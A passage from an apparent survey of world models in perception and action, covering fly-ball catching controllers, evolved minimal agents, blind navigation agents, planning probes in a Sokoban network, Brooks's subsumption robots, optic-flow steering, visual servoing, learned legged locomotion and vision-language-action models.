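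Air resistance caused trouble for the predictive controllers whenever their model of it was wrong. With the study's figures for a baseball, a ball hit at 30 metres a second and 45 degrees would travel about 92 metres in a vacuum but only about 60 through air, so a fielder whose model leaves out the air starts by running to the wrong place. The angular controllers needed no figure for air resistance. If the fielder keeps the tangent equal to ct, where t is the time since the hit and c is a constant, then

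horizontal distance to the ball = height of the ball / (ct).

When the height reaches zero, so does the distance, whatever path the ball took. Chapman proved his result for a parabola, but the rule works for any flight if the fielder can run fast enough to keep the tangent on course.

Random noise had the opposite effect. A controller that cancels optical acceleration has to calculate it from successive readings of the tangent, here taken a sixtieth of a second apart. If each reading is off by about 0.001, the calculated acceleration will typically be off by about 9 per second squared, while the true value midway through a four-second flight is less than 0.1 for a fielder standing 10 metres too far back. Höfer and colleagues therefore designed angular controllers that compare the tangent's present rate of rise with its rate a little earlier, or just after the hit, and average over several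 readings. These coped with moderate noise but not heavy noise. The predictive controllers lost much less accuracy because they could check each reading against the path their model predicted.

The redesigned controllers also answer the objection that people are too poor at seeing acceleration to use Chapman's strategy. One of them stores the initial rate of rise for the whole flight, so it has an inner state, but the stored number does not represent where the ball is or where it will land. Which method would do better on a real field depends on whether air resistance or random noise matters more there, and Höfer and colleagues say only real-world experiments can settle this.

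### Why angles do not support prediction

A description of the present is *Markov* if also knowing its past values would not improve predictions made from it. A ball's position and velocity are Markov for anyone who knows the gravity and air resistance. Höfer and colleagues prove that the tangent of the elevation angle is not Markov, nor is its rate of rise or its acceleration.

Suppose someone drops two balls in front of a motionless observer, one from a metre above eye level and a metre away, the other from ten metres above eye level and ten metres away. Both start at 45 degrees above eye level, and at the moment of release neither angle is changing. But the near ball falls to eye level in 0.45 seconds and the far one in 1.43. The observer therefore cannot work out how long a ball will take to fall from just its angle and the angle's rate of change at that moment.

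Höfer and colleagues conclude that adding a model is not enough to make the angular controller predictive, and that the choice of input matters more than whether the controller has a model. Some of the missing information can still be recovered. In the example, the tangent's acceleration at release is −g/d, so an observer who knew g and could measure this acceleration could calculate the distance d. Höfer and colleagues allow that several such variables together might be nearly Markov. An agent that relies on just one of them has nothing to extrapolate from when the ball goes out of sight.

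Höfer and colleagues also tested whether a general search procedure would find an angular rule if it started with no information about angles or the physics of flight. The fielder now had a camera with a single row of 18 pixels, and its acceleration was a weighted sum of pixel values. An evolutionary algorithm tried sets of weights, kept those that brought the fielder closest to the ball, and varied them to produce new sets. The researchers repeated the search with different inputs, such as the present image, an earlier image, or the change from one image to the next.

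The best controller compared how the image was changing with how it had changed just after the hit. It missed by an average of 3 centimetres. Its commands agreed with those of a hand-written version of Chapman's strategy 89 percent of the time, and its weights nearly matched that version's for the pixels in which the ball appeared. But it had learned to handle only balls coming from one side.

Chapman's strategy had little competition in this search because a fixed weighted sum cannot reproduce the predictive controllers, whose settings have to change as the landing approaches. The training also included air resistance but no random noise. Höfer and colleagues acknowledge both restrictions. The experiment makes it more plausible that evolution or practice could arrive at Chapman's strategy without any understanding of why it works, but it does not show that a learner able to use either method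 would prefer Chapman's strategy to prediction.

### One planner, both kinds of behaviour

In *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies*, Belousov, Neumann and colleagues (2016) produced both reactive and predictive catching with a single simulated fielder that always has a model. At each step, the fielder estimates where it and the ball are, and how uncertain that estimate is. It plans a whole run, weighing how far it expects to miss the ball against effort and uncertainty, then makes the first move and plans again. It sees most clearly at the centre of its gaze and runs faster forwards than backwards.

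Belousov and colleagues first simulated an experiment that had been done on people, in which a ball flew 15 metres in 3 seconds and the fielder started about 6 metres from the landing point. The simulated fielder watched the ball throughout. The tangent of the elevation angle rose steadily, and the ball's bearing stayed constant to within 5 degrees. The run satisfied four rules that other researchers had proposed as alternatives to prediction. In another scenario, the ball was going over the fielder's head, and the fielder could not reach the landing point in time by running backwards. Like Willie Mays, it turned its back on the ball and sprinted, then looked round again near the end. None of the four rules described this behaviour.

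Two ratios determined how the fielder behaved in that second scenario:

- **Noise in the flight against noise in the view.** If the ball's flight is erratic compared with how well the fielder can see it, a forecast soon goes out of date, and the fielder keeps turning round to look.
- **Reaction time against flight time.** If the flight is predictable but reacting takes up much of it, new observations come too late to help, and the fielder runs straight to the predicted place.

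The fielder missed when the ball's flight was very erratic and its own reactions were also slow. If the fielder started close enough to keep the ball in view, an erratic flight made it run purely reactively. Theorists can use these ratios to predict what should shift the balance in mixed control, and experimenters could vary both ratios with human fielders.

This fielder was planning with a model even when its run fitted Chapman's rule, so the path alone would not reveal the method, as with Straub and Rothkopf's simulated walkers. Höfer and colleagues included Belousov's planner in their comparison, where it handled random noise very well but missed balls slowed by air resistance, which its model ignored.

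### Agents with a handful of neurons

Höfer and Belousov chose what went into their fielders. Another approach is to specify only the task and the agent's parts, let simulated evolution set the connections between them, and then study how the evolved agent works. The best-known example is Beer's *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003).

Beer's agent slides left and right along the bottom of a flat world while circles and diamonds fall towards it one at a time. It has to catch the circles and avoid the diamonds. Its eye consists of seven rays spread over 30 degrees, each of which responds more strongly the nearer an object is. Seven sensory neurons pass these signals to five interneurons, which connect to one another and to two motor neurons. The state sᵢ of each interneuron changes according to

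τᵢ dsᵢ/dt = −sᵢ + Σ (weighted outputs of the neurons connected to it),

where τᵢ sets how slowly the neuron responds. Because a neuron's state takes time to change, it depends on earlier input as well as present input.

After 80 generations, the best agent scored 97 percent on 10,000 random trials. It first moves to centre any object in its view, then scans back and forth beneath it. Under a circle, the scans get smaller until the agent comes to rest where it can catch the circle. Under a diamond, it moves well away. The agent therefore tells the shapes apart by moving, without first building anything like Marr's description of a solid shape. If a diamond falls exactly along the agent's midline, the agent catches it by mistake, because its body, its neurons and the object are all symmetrical, so nothing can push the agent to one side.

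Beer analysed the agent with the mathematics of dynamical systems. Fourteen numbers describe the neurons and two describe the object's position, so the agent and its world form a single system of sixteen variables. Beer studied how this system moves from one state to the next, then separated the agent's contribution from that of its surroundings and traced the agent's part to individual neurons. This kind of explanation focuses on how an inner state affects the agent's response to later input. Beer does not need to say what the state is about, and presents the result as a challenge to traditional ideas of representation.

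In *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, Clark called Beer's analysis a tour de force and took it as an attempt to start explaining behaviour that seems at least minimally cognitive with dynamical approaches. By the standard Clark and Toribio had set, this is only a small step, because the falling object is present throughout the trial. Virgo and colleagues count Beer's agents among the apparent counterexamples to Conant and Ashby's claim about good regulators, but under their own definition an observer could credit these agents with beliefs too.

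Some of the agent's neurons must behave differently under a circle than under a diamond, because its responses differ, but this is true of any device that sorts things and doesn't show that the agent represents a circle. A better test would be to let a circle fall and, halfway down, set the interneurons to the values they would have had under a diamond. If the agent then moved away from the circle while its rays were still detecting it, the altered state would have stood in for the shape and misrepresented it. If a few more moments of sensing brought the agent back, there would be little reason to speak of a representation. Either way, Beer's equations would still completely describe what happened.

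Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, tried to replace such arguments with a measurement. They defined representation as

R = I(E : M | S),

the number of bits that an agent's inner states M carry about its environment E beyond what its sensors S reveal at that moment. A digital camera scores zero, because the light reaching its chip completely determines its inner state. Their agents had to catch small blocks and avoid large ones that fell diagonally, using four sensors with a gap in the middle. A small block can hide in this gap. If it is equally likely to be moving left or right, and the agent's inner state differs between the two cases, that state carries one bit about the direction.

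R increased as the agents evolved and got better at the task, which supports the view that selection favours inner states that make up for what the sensors miss. But R measures only information, so an inner state could score well even if nothing the agent did depended on it. R therefore leaves out the part of this report's definition of representation that concerns guiding behaviour.

An agent doesn't always need memory to deal with an ambiguous view. *Reactive agents and perceptual ambiguity*, by Van Dartel, Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and colleagues, took up Stefano Nolfi's 2002 finding that agents responding only to their current input can cope with ambiguity in a simple model. An agent may keep moving until its view is no longer ambiguous. Beer's scanning agent also gets much of its information through movement. According to *Counting with Cilia*, Beer and Williams later described agents of this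 kind in terms of both information and dynamics and found the two descriptions complementary. That seems right, and it means that a successful dynamical analysis is not evidence against representations.

### Finding the way without sight

The same issue is harder to resolve in larger networks trained by trial and error, because nobody can follow thousands of neurons through their equations. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents to reach a point such as "5 metres north and 2 metres west" in digital copies of real houses. The agents could not see, hear or feel the walls. They received only the goal's position and their own position and heading relative to the start. A desert ant has to keep its own running total of that position and heading. The agents learned from rewards for getting closer to the goal and reaching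 it, and nothing in their design favoured building a map.

In houses they had never been in, these agents reached the goal 95.1 percent of the time, about as often as an agent with a depth camera, but their paths were less direct. On a scale where 100 percent means always succeeding by the shortest route, they scored 62.9 percent, while the sighted agent scored 83 percent. An agent that simply headed for the goal and followed any wall it hit scored only 46 percent, even when an oracle chose which way it turned at each wall.

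The blind agents depended on memory and almost always failed when Wijmans and colleagues limited them to their latest reading. Longer memory improved their performance up to about 1,000 steps, during which an agent travels some 89 metres. The agents had also developed a kind of touch. Wijmans and colleagues could tell with 96 percent accuracy whether an agent had just bumped into something, using 10 of the 3,072 numbers in its memory.

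To find out what else the memory contained, the researchers gave the first agent's final memory to a second agent, which started from the same place and scored 85 percent. The second agent left out detours, and on trials where the first had done worse than average, it also cut across floor the first had never crossed. The memory was equally useful for the journey back. However, second agents that started with an empty memory also did better than the originals, so the gain from 62.9 to 85 percent overstates the memory's effect. The transplanted memory added 13 percentage points over the score of the agents that started with an empty one.

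A decoder was trained to draw a floor plan from the agent's memory. Its plans overlapped with the real ones by 32.5 percent, measured as the area common to both plans divided by the area covered by either. The figure was 12.5 percent with the memory of an untrained network that had followed the same path. The decoder often drew a second wall parallel to one the agent had followed, as in a corridor, a guess that must have come partly from what the decoder had learned about houses.

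These results show that the memory contains much information about the layout of the house, in a form that another network can learn to use. It is less certain that the first agent uses this information as a map. Wijmans and colleagues trained the second agent on transplanted memories, so it is a sort of decoder. They did not test the first agent's use of the information by altering the remembered position of a doorway and checking whether the agent then walked into the wall. They also do not claim that the agent has a cognitive map in O'Keefe and Nadel's sense, because such a map would let an agent find its way without being told where it had started.

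Two other results show how much depends on the training. Agents that practised in a single house with fixed coordinates learned its shortest paths rather than a way of exploring, and never reached the goal in a different house. And when Wijmans and colleagues tried to decode floor plans from the memory of an agent with a depth camera, they found no convincing evidence of a map. The decoded plans scored slightly worse on the overlap measure than those from an untrained agent (40.1 against 42.9 percent), though they scored better on another measure. A sighted agent may keep a sparser record, such as a graph of places, and get the details by looking. Gibson would have expected something like this. The blind agents' maps are evidence about what an agent builds when its senses give it very little information.

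### Plans in an agent that nobody taught to plan

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse onto marked targets. The player cannot pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and may make the puzzle impossible to finish. The whole board is visible, so the player does not have to remember hidden objects, but a good player still has to work out where each push will lead.

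Arthur Guez and colleagues showed in 2019 that a network trained by model-free learning could play Sokoban well, and that it solved more puzzles when given extra time before moving. The network could have been planning, or it could have learned a large collection of rules of thumb. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined the inner workings of such a network in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Its memory has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers in each layer for each of the 64 squares. The network updates these numbers three times before every move.

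Bush and colleagues trained two kinds of probe on these numbers. One predicts whether the player will later step onto a given square, and from which direction; the other predicts whether the player will push a box off that square, and which way. Both did far better than probes that received only the picture of the board, so the numbers already encoded much of what the network would do later. Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, and the network sometimes replaced a short, blocked route with a longer one. When the researchers made the player wait for five turns, the decoded routes became more accurate.

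None of this proves that the plans affect the moves. Bush and colleagues tested that by changing the plans. For each prediction a probe can make, such as "the player will never step here", the probe has learned a direction w in the space of 32 numbers. Adding it to the numbers g for one square,

g′ = g + w,

should make the network treat that prediction as true. They made up puzzles with a short route and a long one, marked the short route as "never", and marked the first square of the long route with the direction that led along it. An intervention counted as successful only if the player then solved the puzzle by the long route. As a control, they added random directions of similar size.

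| What the altered plan concerned | Layer of the network | Success with the probe's directions | Success with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player's own route | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's route | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random changes also sent the player the long way round in about three cases out of ten, so disturbing the network is sometimes enough to cause the detour. Targeted changes did so much more often, especially for the player's own route. The altered player still finished the puzzle, so the changes had not simply made it clumsy. Like the experiment on de Lavilléon's mice, this comes close to the test set out in the philosophical arguments, although the altered state here represents a future move rather than a hidden place.

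A network could store good moves without any record of what they do, so the presence of a plan does not establish that it has a world model. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found part of such a record in a Sokoban network of the same general type. Some of the numbers for each square record the direction in which the player will push a box from there. The connections between neighbouring squares encode how each push changes a box's position. If the plan is to push a box right from one square, these connections extend it to the next square on the right. Obstacles produce negative values that travel back along the route and erase its last few steps, so that another route can replace it. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the connections as part of a learned transition model, which is a partial world model in the sense used here.

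Bush and colleagues also found that these representations appeared during training at about the same time as the ability to benefit from extra thinking time. The result goes beyond the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which leaves open whether an agent uses the model that its choices reveal. It also challenges the view that rich enough information makes inner models unnecessary, because the Sokoban player has complete information about the present scene at every step and still learned to predict what its moves would lead to.

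### From small worlds to larger ones

A single network that learned to plan, even in a small world, refutes the claim that model-free learning can never produce planning. The angular fielder similarly refutes the claim that nobody could catch a fly ball without predicting its path. Neither result shows how common these solutions are or which of them people use.

Claims about what agents generally learn need evidence from a wider range of agents and worlds. In Sokoban, each move has a fixed result that affects only nearby squares, and the network's memory has the same shape as the board. Both features make it easier for the network to plan one square at a time and for researchers to find the plan. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in another type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a general-purpose network can learn to plan in an arbitrary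 environment. Their method also requires researchers to guess beforehand what a plan might consist of. In a world without squares, failing to find a plan could mean there was none or the guess was wrong.

The blind navigators have different advantages. They know exactly where they are, their movements never go wrong, and houses are full of straight walls and corridors. Wijmans and colleagues say it is unclear whether the results would hold for a drone in a large forest. Most robots also have cameras, and the evidence for a map became doubtful when the agent had a depth camera, even though the task and the houses stayed much the same.

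## Robots built to act without a world model

Unlike Wijmans's simulated navigators, a physical robot can never determine its exact position. Its wheels slip, shadows make its camera images hard to interpret, and people move the furniture, so any model it has of the room soon becomes inaccurate. Some engineers responded by giving robots ways to correct their models, while others, from the mid-1980s, tried to build robots that didn't use one.

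### Shakey

The Stanford Research Institute developed Shakey between 1966 and 1972. It was a rack of electronics on wheels, with a television camera, a rangefinder and touch-sensitive whiskers, and a large computer controlled it by radio. Nilsson (1984), in *Shakey the Robot*, collects the project's technical reports, which describe a cycle of four steps:

1. **Sense.** The camera takes a picture, and vision programs look for blocks and doorways in it.
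2. **Model.** The computer stores what they find as logical statements, such as "box 2 is in this room".
3. **Plan.** A program called STRIPS searches for a series of actions that would make the goal true. For every action it has a list of the conditions required, the statements the action makes false and the statements it makes true. To go through a door, for example, Shakey must be next to the door and nothing may block it. Afterwards Shakey is in the next room.
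4. **Act.** A supervising program starts one action, checks the result against the plan, and then continues, switches to another version of the plan or asks STRIPS for a new one.

Because STRIPS works out what each action would change, Shakey had a world model in the strict sense and not just a map.

In one planned experiment, Shakey was to block a doorway with a box while the researchers put an unexpected second box in its path. The vision programs would find the obstacle and add it to the model, assuming "perhaps optimistically" that Shakey could push it. The supervising program would then choose a route through another room. Nilsson describes the results the team expected rather than an actual run. But *Shakey*, a 2017 retrospective by Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, including two of the robot's builders, confirms that the system could detect failures and replan.

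Shakey was brittle mainly because it saw poorly. The team painted the robot's blocks plain red, grey or white, kept the lighting even and chose floor tiles without visible markings. Shakey tracked its position by counting the turns of its motors, and the likely error grew with every movement until the robot had to stop and photograph a landmark such as a doorjamb. Kuipers and colleagues estimate that it probably travelled less than a kilometre in total.

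Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, complained that Shakey and similar robots ran "excruciatingly slowly" even on the most powerful computers available, because building the model took up so much processing time. They also depended on their surroundings staying still, though Shakey's experimenters might secretly move one block during a run of many hours. The Stanford Cart, a similar robot, failed when shadows moved with the sun and upset its estimate of its own position.

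### Allen's three layers

Shakey's programs worked in sequence, so a fault in vision disabled everything after it. Brooks, at MIT, divided the work by behaviour instead. In his *subsumption architecture*, each layer links sensors to motors by itself, all the layers run at once, and a higher layer can replace the output of a lower one. Allen, the first robot he built this way, had a ring of sonar sensors and three layers:

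- **Avoid.** Every sonar echo counts as a push away from whatever caused it, and the push weakens with the square of the distance. A person 1 metre away pushes four times as hard as a wall 2 metres away. Allen moves in the direction of the combined pushes, and a separate reflex stops it if something is right in front.
- **Wander.** Every ten seconds or so, this layer picks a random heading, combines it with the pushes and sends the result to the motors.
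- **Explore.** This layer uses the sonar to find a distant open place and substitutes the heading to that place for the random one. It checks Allen's progress by counting wheel turns.

If someone stepped in front of Allen as it crossed a room, the pushes would turn it aside. Once the person had gone, the explore layer's heading would bring it back on course, without Allen having recorded that anyone was there. Brooks could also test the avoid layer on its own before adding anything else, and a fault in exploring would not make the robot run into people. According to MIT Technology Review's *Rodney Brooks*, one senior colleague whispered to another during a talk about Allen, asking why Brooks was throwing his career away.

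Brooks's slogan was "The world is its own best model." A robot that needs to know where a chair is can look again instead of relying on a stored record that may be out of date. Gibson would have agreed, but looking again works only for things within range of the sensors. Allen's explore layer already kept a stored record. It counted wheel turns to track how far the robot had got towards a place, much as the desert ant keeps a running total, and the count would have been wrong if someone had picked Allen up and moved it. Brooks himself describes this layer as non-reactive.

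### Soda cans and landmarks

Jonathan Connell built Allen's successor, Herbert, which fit the slogan more closely. Herbert wandered around offices looking for soda cans and took them back to its starting point. No part of its program stored anything for more than three seconds, and its behaviours did not send one another messages. When the can-finding behaviour had parked Herbert in front of a can, the arm's program detected that the wheels had stopped and made the arm reach. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, so a person could also give Herbert a can.

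To get home, Herbert followed rules such as "when passing through a door southbound, turn left". It had one set of rules for the way out and another for the way back, and the gap between its fingers determined which set applied. The hand served as a one-bit memory. Presumably, if someone had taken the can away halfway home, Herbert would have switched back to its outward rules. Brooks reports more than 100 successful pick-ups and many hours of reliable navigation, but only one run in which Herbert did the whole job.

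Maja Matarić's robot Toto, from the same laboratory, did build a map. As it followed walls, it assigned a small piece of its network to each landmark it detected and linked neighbouring landmarks. To send Toto to a landmark, a higher layer activated the piece for it. The activation spread along the links, adding up path length. When it reached the piece for Toto's current position, it gave a recommended direction. The pieces also predicted which landmark would come next.

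Toto's map was a world model, much like the labelled graph that Warren thinks people use. Brooks presents Toto as a success for his approach and says that critics were wrong to accuse him of rejecting all representation. He rejected complete, central, symbolic descriptions of the surroundings that a separate planner manipulates. He accepted partial models if a task needed them and they were part of the machinery that did the task. This position is easier to defend than the slogan, but it no longer includes the claim that robots can do without prediction.

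### Kirsh's objection

Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, asked how far a robot of this kind could go. He granted that a startling amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning. Even a jigsaw puzzle can be done mostly by eye, since a correctly placed piece never spoils a later move and there is no need to look ahead. But he thought that the method works only where the surroundings contain enough perceptible cues to determine an action with no irreversibly bad consequences. He listed five kinds of activity that often fail this condition:

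- dealing with other agents, whose behaviour one has to predict
- responding to things beyond the reach of the senses, including future dangers
- using information that does not depend on one's own viewpoint, such as a recipe or advice
- solving problems, such as how many sheets of paper a parcel needs
- creative activity, such as conversation or music.

Making tea involves several of these. Pouring and stirring may need only good reflexes, but whoever makes the tea has to work out how many cups to bring, whether they will stack on the tray and whether the stack will stay upright on the way to the parlour.

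Kirsh also doubted that skills would transfer. A grasping routine triggered by a red streak and a shiny curved surface will pick up a Coke can but not a coffee cup. The two share few such cues, though a more abstract description would make their similarity obvious. For Kirsh, having a concept means being able to find what different things share and combine it with other ideas, including ideas about what might have been. He allowed that a machine might do this without containing anything that looks like a symbol.

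Brooks's paper addresses the same doubts Kirsh raised, though it does not mention him. Brooks argued that most of daily life is routine activity, and that evolution took far longer to perfect moving and perceiving than to add reasoning, so engineers should expect those to be the hard part. He dismissed proposals to put a conventional reasoning program on top of a reactive robot because he thought they only postponed the moment when the reasoning fails. He expected thought to emerge as robots coped with more complicated surroundings, but admitted that nobody could yet say whether his approach or symbolic AI would scale up.

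The evolutionary argument is a good reason to start with perception and movement, but it doesn't show that reasoning will follow without further design. Toto is better evidence for Brooks's view, because it handled places out of sight, one of the items on Kirsh's list, without a central planner. However, its map was useful only for getting to landmarks, while a person who knows the same corridor can also advise a visitor to avoid it at lunchtime.

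### Steering by optic flow

Other researchers took their designs directly from Gibson. Honeybees fly down the middle of a corridor by keeping the speed of optic flow equal on both sides. In its usual form, the rule for a robot is

ω = k (L − R) / (L + R),

where L and R are the speeds of flow on the left and right, ω is how fast the robot should turn to the right, and k is a constant.

Suppose a robot moves at 0.5 metres a second along a corridor 2 metres wide, 0.4 metres from the left wall. By the law of flow, points directly beside it move across its view at 1.25 radians a second on the left and 0.31 on the right, so the fraction is 0.6. If k is 0.5 radians a second, the robot turns right at about 17 degrees a second. At twice the speed, both flows double and the fraction is still 0.6. The fraction also equals the robot's distance from the midline, 0.6 metres, divided by half the corridor's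 width, 1 metre. The flow therefore specifies where the robot is between the walls, although the robot measures neither distance nor speed.

A working robot needs more than this equation. Turning right adds to the flow on the left and reduces it on the right, so the robot would turn more and more sharply unless it subtracted the effect of its own rotation. If it looked only sideways, it would also weave, because the rule stops the turn only at the midline, when the robot is already heading for the other wall. Looking partly forwards helps, since flow then increases on whichever side the robot is heading for. Blank walls produce no measurable flow, and a wall straight ahead produces equal flow on both sides, so the robot would continue towards it as if the path were clear.

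*Ecological Robotics* (Duchon, Warren and Kaelbling, 1995) describes a small robot that used control laws based on optic flow to avoid obstacles and play tag. A later paper with the same title (Duchon, Kaelbling and Warren, 1998) describes two robots that avoided obstacles and chased or fled from moving targets, again using only optic flow. These robots show that online control works with real cameras and motors. But everything they had to respond to was in view, so they did not test Kirsh's objection.

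People seem to use flow less than bees do. In *A Visual Equalization Strategy for Locomotor Control*, people steering down a corridor gave a weight of 0.27 to the balance of flow and 0.62 to the balance of the splay angles, the slants at which the bottom edges of the two walls appear to run towards the horizon. They were still steering by patterns in the light, but a designer who wanted to imitate them would have to combine several patterns.

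Later work on flying robots was still limited by the fact that optic flow gives distance only as a ratio to speed. A drone can land by keeping the flow constant, which makes it slow down as it descends. Near the ground, the same correction changes the flow much more, and the drone starts to oscillate. Guido de Croon and colleagues used this oscillation to estimate the drone's height, because it begins at a predictable height. In 2021 they reported drones that learned from these oscillations to judge distance by the appearance of the ground, and then landed faster and more smoothly.

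### Correcting the image or locating the object

Engineers who guide robot arms with cameras have compared the two approaches more closely than anyone else. In image-based visual servoing, the arm moves until chosen features, such as the corners of a box, are at the right places in the image. The standard rule for the camera's velocity v is

v = −λ L⁺ (s − s*),

where s is the present position of the features in the image, s* is where they should be, and λ sets the speed. The matrix L describes how the features would move if the camera moved, and L⁺ reverses this to find the movement that reduces the error. In position-based servoing, the program first uses the image to estimate where the object is in space, then moves the arm to close the remaining distance.

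The two methods react differently to a badly calibrated camera. Suppose a camera on a robot's wrist has a focal length of 500 pixels, and the gripper sits 10 centimetres to its right. When the gripper is lined up with a cup half a metre ahead, the cup appears 100 pixels to the right of the image's centre. An engineer can line the gripper up once by hand and store "100 pixels" as the goal. If the program wrongly takes the focal length to be 550, the image-based arm will move at a slightly different speed but stop in the right place. A position-based program that knows the distance from a rangefinder calculates the sideways offset as pixels × distance / focal length. It reaches its target of 10 centimetres only when the cup is at 110 pixels, so the gripper ends up a centimetre off. (Much of this error cancels if the engineer also measures the goal position through the faulty camera.)

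Image-based servoing can also fail. The interaction matrix L depends on the distance to the object, and a very bad estimate of that distance can make the arm unstable. In 1998 François Chaumette described another failure, which occurs when the camera has to rotate 180 degrees about its line of sight. The shortest path for each feature to its goal is then a straight line through the centre of the image. The camera can produce that pattern only by backing away, so it retreats from the object and never turns. A position-based controller rotates the camera, but it doesn't control how the features move in the image, so the object may slip out of view.

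When the camera loses sight of the target, an image-based controller can no longer measure its error, so it can only stop or repeat its last command. A position-based controller can continue towards the stored position, and will succeed if nobody has moved the object. People can likewise walk a few metres to a remembered target without seeing it.

Image-based servoing is therefore better for precise work on an object in view, and position-based servoing is better for large movements and interruptions. Neither is a pure example of control with or without a world model. Position-based servoing stores the object's position, which represents the scene but predicts nothing. Image-based servoing keeps no record of where the object is, but its matrix L contains a forward model, since it specifies how each camera movement would change the image.

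### Where the approach stopped scaling

Brooks's robots showed that a machine could move safely among people using very little computation, and that observers readily assume such a machine has plans when it doesn't. Many who watched Herbert would have assumed it had a map. But other engineers who tried the subsumption architecture found it hard to extend. Higher layers interfered with lower ones, so a small change to one behaviour could mean redesigning the whole controller. Because behaviours communicated only through the world, they also ran into trouble when two situations looked alike but called for different actions. Herbert's fingers had resolved one such ambiguity, but a robot with many tasks faces many.

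The case against world models weakened as computers improved. Brooks had been right that robots using such models were slow in the 1980s, but the slowness turned out to come from the hardware. Kuipers and colleagues put the largest suitable machine of 1966 at 250,000 additions a second and a modern desktop at about four billion operations, some 16,000 times as many. They also report that three robots at Carnegie Mellon University that navigate with maps had travelled 1,000 kilometres through its buildings by November 2014. Better methods for tracking uncertainty also helped by letting a robot correct its map and its position together.

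Robot vacuum cleaners also began without maps and later gained them. Brooks co-founded iRobot, whose first Roomba, in 2002, cleaned by spiralling, following walls and turning when it bumped into things. This worked, but the robot went over some patches repeatedly and had no record of which rooms it had finished. In 2015 the company added a camera and a map, so that the Roomba could clean in rows and resume where it had left off after recharging.

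Brooks's layered design has lasted better than his restrictions on world models. In 2026, robots that take instructions through vision-language-action models commonly use a separate, faster controller for balance and walking.

### Learning to walk on ground the robot cannot see

Walking looks like the best remaining case for control without models. One of Brooks's six-legged robots learned a steady gait from about 20 trials per leg, using a switch on its belly that detected falls. Modern four-legged robots learn by trial and error in simulation, and many then cross rubble, mud and snow without planning their steps. Some have no cameras. If these robots' controllers responded only to the latest sensor readings, they would strongly support Brooks's view.

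Most successful robots do use some kind of world model. In 2020 Joonho Lee and colleagues trained a controller for the robot ANYmal in two stages. A teacher network learned to walk in simulation with full information about the shape and slipperiness of the ground. A student network then learned to imitate it using only a recent history of readings from the joints and body, which is all the real robot has. A decoder could recover features of the terrain from the student's internal activity. Ashish Kumar and colleagues took a similar approach in 2021. One part of their controller uses the last half-second of movements and commands to estimate a short list of numbers summarising friction, load and other hidden conditions, and another part uses those numbers to choose the next movement.

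These estimates guide the legs because they track something about the ground or the load, and they can be wrong, as when a robot steps from grass onto ice. They are therefore representations. Ecological psychologists could reply that slipperiness is specified by a pattern that takes half a second to unfold, and that the network merely detects it. That reply is fair for a steady surface but less convincing for a case Takahiro Miki and colleagues reported in 2022, in which ANYmal's working cameras made a block of soft foam look like a solid step. The controller's decoded estimate of the ground at first matched the camera data, then changed once a foot sank in.

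A camera doesn't remove the need for memory either, because a robot's hind feet land on ground that has already passed out of the front camera's view. Ananye Agarwal and colleagues showed in 2022 that a robot with a single forward-facing depth camera could climb stairs and cross stepping stones without building an explicit map, but its network had to retain information from images taken moments earlier. In 2021 Nikita Rudin and colleagues trained a network with no memory to cross rough ground, but its input included the heights of the ground around the robot. On the physical robot, those heights came from a map that other software had built from earlier sensor readings.

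The walking controllers support Brooks on planning, since they choose movements directly, without simulating the results. But the system usually includes an estimate of hidden ground, which supports the representationalists on perception. A controller that Junzhe He and colleagues published in 2025 receives a height map of the terrain, and in training it learned to concentrate on the parts where a foot could safely land next. Those places are affordances in Gibson's sense, but the robot finds them in a stored map.

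## Learned robots: direct policies, predicted affordances and world models

While ANYmal only has to find a safe place for each foot, a robot that tidies a kitchen has to find the right mug, a way to hold it and somewhere to put it down, all from one spoken instruction. Engineers have largely given up writing rules for this. Instead, people steer a robot arm through many tasks while cameras record, and a neural network learns to reproduce the movements. Some of the resulting systems turn images and an instruction directly into movement, some first estimate which actions would work, and others first predict what the camera will see.

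### From images straight to movement

Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, was an early vision-language-action model. Its network had already learned to answer questions about pictures, using images and text from the internet. The engineers then trained it on robot recordings in which they had written every movement as a short string of numbers, so that it could answer an instruction with a movement:

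1. The program cuts the camera image into patches and converts each patch, and each piece of the instruction, into a list of numbers.
2. The network combines these lists, layer by layer.
3. It outputs a whole number from 0 to 255 for each part of the movement: three for shifting the hand, three for turning it and one for the fingers. If the hand can shift up to 5 centimetres either way, each step is 0.4 millimetres.
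4. The arm moves, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle starts again.

The team ran about 6,000 trials. In situations that the robot recordings had not covered, RT-2 succeeded 62 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for its predecessor, which had learned almost entirely from robot data.

This cycle has no separate step for working out the mug's shape or position, as Marr's scheme would. Judged by these steps, RT-2 is close to Gibson's walker, who sees a ledge as something to sit on without first describing it. But the steps don't show what the network works out inside its layers, and later models depart from the pattern. π0, from the company Physical Intelligence (2024), produces up to 50 movements at a time, and on its fastest robots it takes in a new image only after half a second. In between, the arm follows movements chosen from an older image, so its control is not purely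 online. Gemini Robotics 1.5, which Google DeepMind (2025) describes as a model that "thinks before taking action", adds a stage of reasoning between the image and the movement.

Gemini Robotics 2.5, a later model in the series, came out on 10 November 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduces it as the company's most capable vision-language-action model. The Chinese news report *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026) says that DeepMind tested it on more than 200 real tasks, such as tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquid with a pipette, and that success rates were 30 to 100 percent higher than the previous baseline, depending on the type of task. These gains are relative, so a 100 percent rise could mean going from 10 percent to 20 or from 45 to 90.

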